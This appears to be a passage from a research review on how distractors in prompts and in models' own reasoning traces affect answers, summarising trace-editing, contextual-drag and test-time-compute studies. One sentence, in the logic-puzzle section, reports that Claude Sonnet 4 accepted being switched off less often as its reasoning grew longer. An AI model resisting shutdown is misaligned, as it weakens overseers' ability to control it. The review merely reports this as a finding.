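If editing a trace changes the model's answer, the text of the trace affects the answer. Counting how often a trace mentions a distractor can't show this. Researchers have swapped words in traces, inserted passages from elsewhere and replaced whole traces, and the answers often change, in some tests more than half the time. But most of these edits put something false or foreign into the trace, whereas in self-priming the model repeats a distractor without any edit.

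### A wrong answer in the trace

Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, split question answering into two stages. A model first receives a question and some passages and writes a trace. The researchers can then change the passages, the trace or both before the model gives a short answer. The questions come from MuSiQue and HotpotQA, which both require combining facts from several passages. Each HotpotQA question comes with two passages that contain the necessary facts and eight distractors, while each MuSiQue question comes with twenty passages, of which two to four are useful.

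In one test, the researchers replaced the correct answer in the trace with the title of a distractor passage. They used four sizes of Qwen3, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and only questions that the model had answered correctly with its original trace. The prompt still contained all the original passages, including those that supported the correct answer. After the edit, 39.9–63.6% of the answers became wrong, depending on the model and dataset. In 27.5–41.8% of cases, the model gave the inserted title as its answer.

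To check that rewording alone didn't cause the errors, the researchers had a small model paraphrase each trace while keeping its names and numbers. Subtracting the errors caused by paraphrasing lowered the error rates by less than five percentage points. Deleting a useful step caused far fewer errors than inserting a wrong answer. When the researchers removed the step most similar to a supporting sentence, 5.4–16.3% of correct answers became wrong.

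This is strong evidence that text in a trace can override the prompt. But the equivalent edit in the pens problem would be to change "3 × 4 = 12" to "3 × 4 = 57" and ask for the answer immediately. A false conclusion is a much stronger influence than a remark that the owner is 57, and the model had no chance to continue reasoning and notice the mistake.

The answers also depended mostly on the end of the trace. For Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, keeping only the last line gave accuracy within 2 points of the full trace, while removing only that line lowered it by 2.9 to 8.5 points. If this holds more widely, a distractor restated early in a trace would affect the answer mainly by changing the conclusion the model later writes.

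### Removing distractors before or after the trace

Li and colleagues also varied when they removed the distractor passages. With distractors present throughout, Qwen3-8B answered 35.0% of MuSiQue questions correctly. Removing them after the model had written its trace raised this to 39.5%, and removing them beforehand raised it to 47.0%. All six models in this comparison gained more from early removal on both datasets.

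Part of the gain on MuSiQue came from how the researchers shortened long prompts. They cut the full set of passages at 12,000 characters, which removed a useful passage from 8.6% of questions, but they never cut the version without distractors. Leaving out those questions changes the three figures only slightly, to 36.6%, 41.1% and 47.8%.

So most of the harm from distractors occurred while the model was writing the trace. Self-priming could be part of the reason, but a distractor can also stop a model from finding the right passage. The correct answer appeared in 47.6% of Qwen3-8B's MuSiQue traces with distractors and 63.0% without them. A trace without the correct answer can lead to an error even if it doesn't mention a distractor.

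Once a trace is wrong, better evidence rarely corrects the answer. In another test, Qwen3-14B wrote its traces from distractor passages alone and got most HotpotQA questions wrong. Giving it the useful passages before it answered, while keeping the old trace, corrected 3.5% of these errors. Replacing the trace with one the model wrote from the useful passages corrected 52.2%.

### Continuing a trace or answering in a new request

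A trace's influence on the answer also depends on where the trace appears. To test this, Li and colleagues made two versions of the evidence for each question. For example, one original passage gives the comedian Jimmy Fallon's real birthplace, and the edited passage gives a different one. The model wrote a trace from one version and was then given the other version when it had to answer.

The researchers asked for the answer in two ways. In "continuation", the trace stayed in the model's thinking section, after the passages, and the model answered directly. In a "separate call", the model received a new request containing the trace, followed by the current passages. The table shows how often the model's answer matched the current passages instead of the outdated trace.

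| Model | HotpotQA, continuation | HotpotQA, separate call | MuSiQue, continuation | MuSiQue, separate call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.0% | 78.0% | 11.8% | 62.1% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 13.6% | 74.2% | 9.5% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.1% | 60.1% | 10.7% | 40.7% |

Yet when the trace and the passages agreed, the trace was about equally useful in both settings. On HotpotQA, for example, it raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy by 4.7 points in each. Deleting the trace would therefore not have revealed the difference between the settings. A study of self-priming that asks for the answer in a new request could find a much smaller effect than occurs when a model finishes its own trace.

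For two of the models, most of the difference came from the order of the text. When the researchers moved the passages in the separate call so that the trace came last, the rate of following the current evidence on HotpotQA fell by 36.4 points for Gemma4-E4B and 31.3 points for Qwen3-14B, but only 7.2 points for gpt-oss-20b.

The models followed the current evidence slightly more often, by 3.2 to 7.7 points, when told that the trace was their own earlier reasoning. This suggests that a second copy of a distractor may matter more because it is close to the answer than because the model wrote it. However, labeling a trace in the request is different from placing it in the model's own thinking section. For gpt-oss-20b, most of the effect came from changing that placement and the accompanying instruction together.

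Distractors made it harder for the models to correct an outdated trace. When the researchers added the original distractor passages to the separate call, Qwen3-14B followed the current evidence on HotpotQA in 45.5% of cases, down from 60.1%. On MuSiQue, the rate for gpt-oss-20b fell from 62.1% to 41.3%. On HotpotQA, the rate for Gemma4-E4B barely changed, while the rate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a larger model, fell from 58.4% to 53.4%.

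Li and colleagues tried two ways of correcting outdated traces, both with Qwen3-14B on HotpotQA. In the first, they instructed the model to compare each step of the trace with the current passages and to trust the passages where they conflicted. This had almost no effect. The model followed the evidence in 12.9% of cases with the instruction and 14.1% without it. But the model had to answer as soon as the trace ended, so it could not write out the comparison.

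The second method let the model reason again from the current passages, with the old trace included as notes that might be wrong. The model then followed the evidence in 86.6% of cases, close to the 90.2% accuracy of its original reasoning on the same passages. The method roughly doubled the text generated, from 77 to 145 tokens per answer. The original traces averaged 68 tokens, so the result may not hold for traces thousands of tokens long.

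### Inserting unhelpful thoughts

Other experiments let the model continue reasoning after the edit. For example, in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) began a model's trace with one of four kinds of text.

- **Uninformative** thoughts are rambling with no content, such as "Let me break this down step by step".
- **Irrelevant** thoughts solve a different question altogether.
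- **Misdirecting** thoughts solve a slightly altered version of the question.
- **Incorrect** thoughts address the right question but make a mistake and reach a wrong answer.

They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on questions in mathematics, science and coding. When asked directly whether a thought was helpful, most of the models recognised the first three kinds as unhelpful but were poor at detecting incorrect thoughts.

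Models could recognise a thought as unhelpful and still fail to recover from it. Every kind of unhelpful thought lowered accuracy when it was already in the trace, and in the worst case a model lost 92% of its original accuracy. Complete but irrelevant thoughts were among the most damaging, even though the larger models identified them almost perfectly.

Larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones. When the inserted text was the first tenth of an irrelevant thought, the smallest model's accuracy was 1.3 times the largest model's. The researchers found a similar pattern in two other model families. They read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's failures after such insertions, and in 28 the model had continued with the irrelevant material. In 29 of the 30, it rechecked its work at least once, but only checked a detail of the wrong problem.

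Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the inserted text raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points for incorrect and complete misdirecting thoughts, but accuracy still reached at most about half its normal level. Telling the model in the prompt to look for mistakes had almost no effect.

In these experiments, being able to recognise a distractor did not ensure that a model would ignore it once it was in the trace, which weakens one defence of reasoning models. However, the inserted text made up the whole opening of the trace, before the model had written anything about the actual question. A model has much more to work with when a sentence about the owner's age appears in the middle of a trace about pens.

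### Interrupting a trace that was going well

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, took traces that had led to correct answers, cut them off at various points, and inserted the first fifth of the same model's trace for a different question. The model then continued from there. Because the same model wrote the inserted text, its style matched the rest of the trace, which avoids one problem with handwritten insertions.

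On mathematics questions that all 15 models had answered correctly eight times out of eight, the models still gave the right answer 74.9% of the time on average. On similarly chosen coding questions, they did so 59.1% of the time.

Recovery rates varied widely between models, and ordinary test scores predicted them poorly. Qwen3-1.7B recovered in 98.4% of cases on the shared mathematics questions, while AM-Thinking-32B, which had the highest mathematics scores of the 15 models, recovered in only 33.4%. Within the Qwen3 family too, larger models could recover less often. The 8-billion-parameter model recovered in 85.9% of cases and the 32-billion-parameter model in 71.8%.

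Training seems to explain part of this. Small models that Li and Goyal trained on correct traces from AM-Thinking-32B recovered less often than those trained on correct traces from other teachers. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching right answers in its own attempts, then eliminated the difference. A tendency to follow irrelevant text can therefore pass from one model to another even when the training data contains no wrong answers.

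The interruption did the most damage at the start of the trace, where models usually restate the question. When the researchers kept the original first paragraph and inserted the foreign text after it, 13 of the 15 models recovered in more than 83.5% of cases on average. Li and Goyal conclude that restating the question anchors the reasoning that follows. The result is consistent with the gains from inserting reminders to look back at the question. However, the experiment didn't test any other kind of first paragraph, so any on-topic opening might have helped as much as a restatement.

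The inserted text in this test is irrelevant to the question but contains no false claim about it, so it resembles a distractor more than the wrong conclusions in the earlier tests do. But it is long, contains its own problem to solve, and is not mentioned in the prompt. A model that continues with it is pursuing another task, whereas a model that writes "12 + 57" is still trying to count pens but has misjudged which numbers matter.

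### Wrong solutions in the prompt

A model may also follow an earlier mistake while trying to correct it. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models one or two incorrect solutions to a problem and told them to check each one before writing their own. They use "contextual drag" to describe how earlier failures tend to make similar errors more likely in new attempts.

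The researchers tested 11 models on up to eight tasks. The incorrect solutions came from strong open-weight models, on problems chosen because those models solved them some but not all of the time. Each model attempted each problem 16 times. The table averages the published scores from four mathematics competitions, the AIME and the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) in 2024 and 2025, with equal weight for each competition.

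| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution | Two wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1% | 92.8% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% | 82.8% |
| Nemotron-32B | 76.1% | 61.6% | 57.4% |
| Nemotron-7B | 61.9% | 48.9% | 47.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 46.8% | 44.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% | 35.7% |
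| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 26.8% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.7% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 11.0% | 6.8% | 6.9% |

One wrong solution lowered the scores of most of the open-weight models by 10 to 16 points, and that of GPT-OSS-20B by 33 points. The three proprietary models lost only 2 to 3 points on average. GPT-5 lost about 6 points on each of the 2025 competitions but almost nothing on those from 2024, and Gemini 3 Pro lost nothing on two of the four. These small averages are uncertain because the four sets contain only 60 problems in total. Half of the published scores for the two Gemini models are also identical, which might be a copying error.

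The open-weight models also lost accuracy on science, general knowledge, code and puzzles. Adding correct solutions to the prompt generally improved accuracy, so the prompt's length doesn't explain the losses. But the instruction to check the solution may have contributed. With the same wrong solutions from HMMT 2025, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy rose from 20.5% to 42.3% when the researchers left that instruction out, compared with 58.6% when it saw no earlier solution. For other models, removing the instruction had a smaller effect or lowered accuracy.

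Drag can also build up over repeated attempts. When GPT-OSS-20B kept revising its own previous answer, its accuracy gradually fell. Taking the majority answer from independent attempts improved accuracy.

### Measuring similarity to the earlier mistake

Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 to find out whether models were following the structure of the wrong solutions. The player receives four whole numbers between 1 and 13 and must combine them with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24, using each number once. Every attempt can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and the operations where the branches join.

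The researchers compared two attempts by their tree edit distance, the smallest number of changes needed to turn one tree into the other. A change can add, remove or relabel a node, so replacing a plus sign with a minus sign counts as one change. Solutions written after a wrong attempt were closer to that attempt than solutions written without it. The same was true with two wrong attempts.

This measure can detect when a model avoids the earlier answer but still follows the same line of thought, which accuracy can't show. Similarity isn't always a mistake, because the prompt allowed the models to reuse sound ideas from the earlier solution, and two attempts might share a correct first step. The comparison shows that the context influenced the models, and the drop in accuracy shows that this influence was harmful overall.

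### Labels and repairs for contextual drag

Cheng and colleagues marked the earlier solution as incorrect throughout the prompt and told the models not to copy its answer, but this did not remove the effect. Averaged over the four competitions, Nemotron-32B improved from 61.6% to 70.7%, compared with 76.1% when it saw no earlier solution. GPT-OSS-20B barely improved, and GPT-OSS-120B fell from 46.8% to 31.3%. On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, five of the six models scored higher with a labelled wrong solution than with none. The label may help on this test partly because it rules out one of the options.

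The researchers also separately analysed the traces in which the model itself had correctly judged the earlier solution to be wrong. On the 2024 AIME problems, Nemotron-7B's accuracy in these traces was 76.0%, above the 67.5% it reached with no earlier solution. GPT-OSS-20B's was 28.5%, far below its usual 51.9%. These comparisons favour the models, since a model that can find the mistake is probably more likely to solve the problem.

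The mixed results on labels suggest that repeating the owner's age may still affect a model's answer even when the model dismisses it, as in "the owner is 57, but that has nothing to do with the pens". But a page of plausible reasoning towards a wrong answer is harder to set aside than a single irrelevant fact, and a model given such reasoning may fail because it can't find a better method.

Cheng and colleagues tested two versions of a repair that cleans up the earlier solution before the model uses it. In "revise", the model corrects the solution first. In "filter", it writes a general plan for the problem without seeing the solution, then keeps only the parts of the solution that seem correct and useful. Filtering worked more consistently. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 16.9% to 43.7%, compared with 47.0% when there was no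 earlier solution, and it brought Nemotron-32B slightly above its normal score. Both methods at least doubled the computation, and neither restored every model's normal score on every task.

The other repair was to train GPT-OSS-20B to start again after finding an error. The researchers built some training examples by taking a trace that correctly rejected a wrong solution and adding a fresh trace that solved the problem without mentioning that solution. Others taught the model to reuse correct solutions. After training, its accuracy with one wrong solution rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on the 2024 AIME problems, but only from 18.8% to 20.7% on the 2025 ones. The trained model also made less use of correct earlier solutions.

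### Errors from earlier turns

On some tasks, reasoning seems to prevent earlier errors from spreading. The self-conditioning experiments in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* used a simple task that can run for many turns. The model receives a list of common words, each paired with a number. In each turn, it gets one word and must add that word's number to a running total.

The researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen proportion were wrong, then measured its accuracy on the 100th turn. They counted an answer as correct if the model had added the right amount to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so carrying an earlier error forward could not by itself lower the accuracy.

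Models that answered without reasoning made more mistakes as the proportion of wrong answers in their history rose. Larger models were no less susceptible. Some with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free history but still got worse when the researchers added errors. Asking models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. The study suggests that reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of continuing a pattern, or that the software may have protected them by removing earlier traces from the context. Their new traces did not refer to their earlier answers.

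If the second reason is right, the protection would not extend to self-priming, because the current trace stays in the context until the model answers. The contrast with contextual drag also suggests this. In that case, the prompt told reasoning models to examine the earlier mistake, and many did worse as a result.

### Text written after the answer is settled

Editing the trace can change the answer even if the original text had no influence on it. A model that settled on 69 before mentioning the owner's age might still change its answer if a researcher wrote a new conclusion into the trace. So when judging whether the original text influenced the answer, it matters when the model settled on that answer, as well as whether edits can change it.

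In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on seven sets of reasoning problems. After each step of a trace, they used the logit lens, which converts the network's internal state into probabilities for the next token. They treated the model as committed to the correct answer once that answer's probability passed 30%, then checked whether the trace had stated the answer yet.

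The two signals agreed on 61.9% of steps on average, but agreement varied greatly between tasks. It was 91.4% for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of logic problems and only 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a set of planning problems. On one of the planning problems, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had committed to its answer by the first step but kept writing.

The researchers sorted the mismatches into five overlapping types. In the most common type, which made up 58.0% of the total, the trace continued but the internal signal hardly moved. Replacing the text of steps that showed only this pattern changed accuracy by 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. A test that cut traces short also suggested that much of this text had no effect on the answer.

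This is a serious objection to assuming that every sentence in a trace, particularly a late one, influences the answer. It can't rule out self-priming, though, because the method tracks only the probability of the correct answer, which is 12 in the pens problem. A model that had settled on 69 would look undecided, so the study provides little evidence about when distractor-driven answers form.

Other evidence shows that the trace as a whole often affects the answer. Li, Shi and Li found that removing the trace changed 44.8% of Qwen3-4B's answers on HotpotQA, while removing all the passages and keeping the trace changed 24.0%. Both findings can be true if the early part of a trace decides the answer and much of the later part adds nothing.

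To check whether restating a distractor affected the answer, a researcher could measure the probability of the answer 69 just before and just after the model writes "the owner is 57". If the probability is already high before that sentence, the restatement probably came too late to matter. If it rises afterwards, the sentence may have contributed, and rerunning the trace without the sentence would test that.

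### The closest experiment

A further condition in the two-stage study matches the definition of self-priming most closely. Li and colleagues had Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B write traces without any distractor passages, then added the distractors to the prompt before the models answered. In the usual case, used for comparison, the distractors are in the prompt from the start. The prompt contains distractors in both cases when the models answer, so only the trace differs. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one.

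| Model and dataset | Distractors throughout | Only during the trace | Only during the answer | No distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 48.0% | 50.2% | 51.2% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, MuSiQue | 29.6% | 33.2% | 41.3% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, HotpotQA | 53.2% | 53.6% | 55.3% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, MuSiQue | 35.9% | 37.2% | 47.5% | 48.3% |

Distractors lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy on MuSiQue by 12.4 points, but by only 0.8 points when the model had written its trace without them. The other 11.6 points therefore depended on the distractors being present while the model wrote the trace, although the shortened MuSiQue prompts probably account for some of that. For Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA, 3.2 points of the 6-point drop depended on the trace in the same way.

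Self-priming could account for anything from none to most of the points that depend on the trace. Replacing the whole trace removes every effect the distractors had on it, including cases where the model chose the wrong passage or overlooked useful facts. The scores also combine all errors, so they don't show how many came from a distractor. Because the model answered as soon as the trace ended, the distractors in the prompt could not influence any further reasoning.

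None of these experiments removes a distractor that the model restated by itself while leaving the rest of the earlier trace unchanged. The Idis study of images comes close by blocking attention to words about the distractor, but it doesn't let the model rewrite what follows. The missing test could adapt Li and colleagues' existing procedure, which deletes the step most similar to a useful passage. It would instead delete the step most similar to a distractor passage, then let the model continue reasoning from that point with the distractor still in the prompt. It would also need a matched run that deletes a neutral step.

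## Whether longer reasoning makes distraction worse

On some problems with distractors, models become less accurate as they reason longer. Self-priming could explain this, because a longer trace gives a model more chances to repeat the distractor. But a trace may also be long because the model has already made a mistake, and extra reasoning gives a model more chances to abandon a correct answer even when the prompt contains no distractor.

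The most detailed evidence comes from Gema and colleagues, who use the term "inverse scaling in test-time compute" to mean that accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. They tested nine reasoning models: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3, and the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B. All nine were released between January and May 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect in models from late 2026.

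### Counting two things

Each question in their main tasks names two things, as in "You have an apple and an orange", and ends by asking how many there are. The answer is always 2. In between, the researchers inserted one to five distractors. The distractors are numerical statements, such as probabilities, in the Misleading Math set, and short pieces of code that suggest another way of counting in the Misleading Python set. Each set has 2,500 questions, 500 for each number of distractors.

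The researchers varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In "controlled overthinking", they gave the model a token budget in the prompt, such as 1,024 or 4,096, and told it to use all of it. For OpenAI's models, they used the low, medium and high settings instead. Models followed their budgets only loosely, but larger budgets produced longer traces. In "natural overthinking", each model chose its own length. The researchers sampled five responses to every question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy at each rank.

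As reasoning traces got longer on Misleading Math, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 85–90%, both when the model chose its own reasoning length and when the prompt set it. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% when it chose its own length, but not when the prompt set it. o3's accuracy was steadier, perhaps partly because it wrote shorter traces. The table shows how accuracy changed with trace length.

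| Model | Prompt sets the length | Model chooses the length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4 | Falls | Falls |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No clear trend | Falls steeply |
| Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B | Rises, then levels off | Falls |
| o4-mini | Rises slightly with several distractors | Falls slightly with several distractors |
| o3-mini, o3 | Stays nearly perfect | Stays nearly perfect, with a small dip for o3 |

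All the models were nearly perfect when they reasoned little or not at all, so the distractors' presence in the prompt was not enough to cause most of the errors, which arose during reasoning. Self-priming would produce this pattern, but so would calculating with the distractors, which a model that answers at once has no room to do. The result therefore can't show whether repeating the distractors did any harm beyond using them.

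Gema and colleagues also read the traces and found that a model typically began with the irrelevant details, considered the simple answer, then went back to the details and got the question wrong. Models also tended to look for a use for every piece of information in the prompt, which is often sensible because most exam questions contain few facts that a solver doesn't need.

### When the distractors did little harm

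The effect of longer reasoning depended on the kind of distractor. On Misleading Python, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80% when the prompt set the reasoning length, but DeepSeek-R1's barely changed. OpenAI's models improved with more reasoning in that setup, although they remained less accurate than Claude Opus 4.

The researchers also tried distractors on unrelated subjects (AI alignment, cognitive biases and philosophy). Accuracy stayed nearly perfect at every reasoning length, dropping by about 2 percentage points at most, even though one distractor included the claim that 90% of models agree with the user that there are four items. Extra reasoning alone therefore does not seem to make models miscount an apple and an orange; the distractor also has to contain something that looks like part of a calculation.

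The irrelevant sentences in GSM-IC contain plausible numbers, yet accuracy stayed high there too. But the researchers tested only reasoning lengths set by the prompt, and the traces were under 1,000 tokens, shorter than those on Misleading Math. GSM-IC problems may have been too easy to produce traces long enough for the effect to appear.

In a further set of 812 questions, the distractor was the wording of the question itself, which imitated a famous paradox but asked something trivial. One question gives a 50.7% chance that at least two people in a room of n share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 again did worse with longer reasoning. Models often began their traces by identifying the paradox ("This problem resembles the Birthday Paradox") and then applied its complicated solution.

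When the prompt set the reasoning length, adding distractors to these questions generally raised accuracy, most of all for o3. Gema and colleagues suggest that the extra text made the paradox harder to recognise, so the models paid more attention to the actual question. This result counts against a simple version of self-priming in which more irrelevant material always means more errors. It also shows that a model can mislead itself with something it adds to the trace, here the name of a paradox, as well as with something it copies.

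### Grades and logic puzzles

In another task, which used real data, the models had to predict students' grades, on a scale from 0 to 10, from facts about their lives such as study hours, sleep and stress. Study time correlated most strongly with the actual grades, at 0.73. When the prompt set how long to reason, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini made worse predictions as they reasoned longer. Claude Opus 4's predictions became less closely tied to study time and more closely tied to sleep and stress. When the models chose how long to reason, most showed no clear trend.

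Giving the models 8 or 16 examples of other students with their grades largely removed the problem, although o3-mini still got worse with longer reasoning. In the traces, the models looked for the most similar students among the examples and based their predictions on those grades. Sleep and stress are less clearly distractors than the owner's age in the pens problem, because they could plausibly affect a grade. Without data, a model can't easily tell how much they matter, and longer reasoning gives it more time to come up with an explanation and accept it.

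The last main task was a set of 200 logic puzzles in which the solver works out, for example, each person's job and where they live. When models chose how long to reason, all nine were less accurate with longer traces. When the prompt set the length, several models were more accurate with longer traces, and most of the others showed no clear trend. In the shortest traces, models worked through the clues systematically, while in the longest they tested many hypotheses and repeatedly reconsidered earlier deductions.

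The smaller puzzles include distracting clues and the largest do not, but the researchers describe the decline as consistent across puzzle sizes, so distractors can't explain the decline on the largest puzzles. Longer reasoning also changed some answers to questions that didn't pose a problem to solve. When Claude Sonnet 4 was asked about being switched off, the share of its responses that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning got longer.

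### The same questions with and without distractors

NoisyBench allows a more direct test because it includes each question with and without a distractor. Lee and colleagues sampled five answers to each question, sorted them by length, and compared the clean version with the hard negative version.

For clean questions, longer reasoning correlated with lower accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, and on a collection of hard reasoning problems, but with higher accuracy on Musique and a set of customer-service tasks. With hard negatives, accuracy fell as reasoning got longer for every model and dataset in the comparison.

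The change on Musique and the customer-service tasks is the most informative result because the questions are the same in both versions. Their difficulty therefore can't explain why accuracy rose with length without distractors but fell with length when they were added. The distractors must have changed the relationship. But they could have led some responses into long, fruitless detours, in which case the extra length would be a result of the mistake.

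Distractors also made the models less certain. As Lee and colleagues increased the number of hard negatives from zero to ten, the models' next-token predictions became more spread out across tokens. An uncertain model may reconsider its answer more often, which would lengthen the trace whether or not the model repeats the distractor.

### Irrelevant text that shortens reasoning

Irrelevant text can also shorten reasoning traces. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave newer models 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, either alone or after a long passage from Shakespeare's plays. All five models wrote shorter traces and were less accurate after the Shakespeare passage.

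| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy, after Shakespeare | Tokens, problem alone | Tokens, after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

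The largest reduction in trace length, 74%, came when Gemini 3 Flash Preview answered graduate-level science questions after solving an unrelated problem in the same conversation. Its accuracy hardly changed (89.6% to 88.7%), so much shorter traces did not always come with a large drop in accuracy.

Most of the missing text came from the end of the trace. On easier mathematics problems, the part of Qwen3-32B's trace before the first candidate answer was 12% shorter with the Shakespeare passage in the prompt, and the part after it was 36% shorter, so the model was checking its work less. To test whether the passage caused this, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished traces, removed the last 64 tokens, and had the model regenerate them with and without the passage in the prompt. The model ended its reasoning within the new stretch 46% of the time with the passage and 21% without it. It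 also wrote "Wait" about half as often with the passage.

The traces that the researchers inspected contained little of the Shakespeare text. Qwen3-32B's traces contained at most a brief note that it was irrelevant. The text therefore mostly reduced accuracy directly, rather than through the reasoning trace. Here, as in the Idis study of irrelevant objects in images, distraction did harm without making the trace longer.

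These results are compatible with the finding that distractors lengthen reasoning, because the distractors were of different kinds. A passage of Shakespeare is plainly unrelated to a mathematics problem, so a model does not need to check it. A hard negative resembles the question, so a model may spend many tokens working out whether it is relevant. Distractor length is a less likely explanation, because the distractors in NoisyBench were also long, at over 12,000 tokens on most datasets. Lee and colleagues also found that longer distractors went with slightly shorter outputs, while distractors more similar to the question went with longer outputs.

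Gema and colleagues compare shorter and longer responses to the same prompt, while Rodionov and colleagues compare the same problem in different prompts. A distractor could therefore shorten traces on average even if the longest of those traces are still the least accurate.

Rodionov and colleagues also lengthened the reasoning after the Shakespeare passage by adding "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of each trace and letting the model continue. With the passage still in the prompt, accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% for Gemma 4 31B and from 67.8% to 68.5% for Qwen3.5-27B. These gains were only about five and three problems, so they could be chance, but they don't suggest that longer reasoning made the distraction worse. When the researchers removed the passage before the recheck, accuracy reached 71.8% and 69.3%.

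### The argument from length to self-priming

Self-priming can explain the falling accuracy only if longer traces contain more restatements of the distractor, those restatements push the answer towards it, and the harm adds up faster than the model can correct it.

Longer traces would contain more restatements if models restated distractors at a constant rate. A model that mentions the owner's age once every 500 tokens would mention it eight times in a 4,000-token trace. But a model can also write thousands of tokens and hardly mention the irrelevant text, as in the brief dismissals of Shakespeare. In the Idis study, longer traces did contain more mentions of text distractors, but their prompts also contained more distractors. Testing the effect of length requires comparing short and long responses to the same prompt.

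The claim that restatements push the answer towards the distractor only repeats the definition of self-priming for each restatement. That claim still lacks evidence, and the length of a trace doesn't provide it, because eight restatements will have no effect on the answer if a single one has none.

Even if each uncritical restatement of a distractor did some harm, rejecting the distractor elsewhere in the trace could cancel it out. For the harm to grow with length, models would have to restate distractors uncritically more often than they reject them, or each rejection would have to help less than each restatement hurts.

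The argument also implies that length should reduce accuracy only when there is a distractor to repeat. The clean questions on which longer answers were less accurate, and the large logic puzzles, show that there is another cause in at least some cases.

### Traces that are long because they went wrong

A model that makes an early mistake may run into contradictions and generate thousands of tokens trying to resolve them. Its trace will then be long and wrong, but the length didn't cause the error. *Thinking Long, but Short* (Metel, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reviews three earlier studies in which shorter answers were right more often on average. One of those studies proposed the same explanation, that answers are short when the model starts soundly and long when it struggles to recover from a flawed start.

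Question difficulty can confound comparisons of response length, just as it confounds counts of mentions. Ranking several responses to each question by length and grouping them by rank removes this problem, because every question contributes one response to each group. Any difference in accuracy between the groups must then come from differences between responses to the same question.

Ranking does not control for those differences. Suppose a model makes an early mistake in a random 30% of its responses, and the mistake always makes the response longer and wrong. The other 70% are always right, and length itself has no effect on accuracy. If a researcher samples five responses to each question and ranks them, the results will be as follows.

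- The shortest response is wrong only if all five contain the mistake. The chance of this is 0.3⁵, or 0.2%, so accuracy in this group is 99.8%.
- The middle response is wrong if at least three of the five contain the mistake, so accuracy is about 84%.
- The longest response is wrong if any of the five contains the mistake. The chance of this is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, so accuracy is only 17%.

This fall is steeper than DeepSeek-R1's, which went from 70% to 30%. Ranking could therefore produce all of the natural results, including the falling curves in NoisyBench, even if longer reasoning never harmed an answer.

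Setting the length in the prompt avoids this problem, because the budget can't depend on a mistake the model has not yet made. If mistakes are usually what make traces long, accuracy should fall with length when models choose the length, but stay level or rise when the prompt sets it. Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 roughly followed this pattern on Misleading Math, as did several models on the logic puzzles. For these models, early mistakes probably explain the drop in accuracy better than length does.

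The Claude models' accuracy on Misleading Math, by contrast, fell even when the prompt set the length. Part of the reason could be the instruction to use every token, which might push a model to find something else to calculate. Gema and colleagues checked this with a third setup, in which they gave the model a token budget but didn't require it to use all of it. All three Claude models still got worse with longer reasoning on Misleading Math. On Misleading Python, however, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was stable in this setup, so the requirement to use every token did contribute there. A large budget might also lead a model to treat the question as harder than it looks. Even so, the Claude results are the best evidence in the study that longer reasoning itself can make distraction worse.

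Metel and colleagues provide some evidence that the text left in the context matters more than the amount of reasoning. They made two small DeepSeek models reconsider their answers many times. In the usual method, all earlier attempts stay in the context, and accuracy eventually falls. Their method, Min-Seek, keeps only the question, the first attempt and the shortest later attempt. With it, accuracy stayed much more stable as the number of attempts grew.

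Min-Seek helped, which suggests that producing more tokens is not harmful in itself. Two possible explanations don't require a distractor. Min-Seek may remove failed attempts that would otherwise lead to similar errors, as in contextual drag, or the model may perform better with less text in its context.

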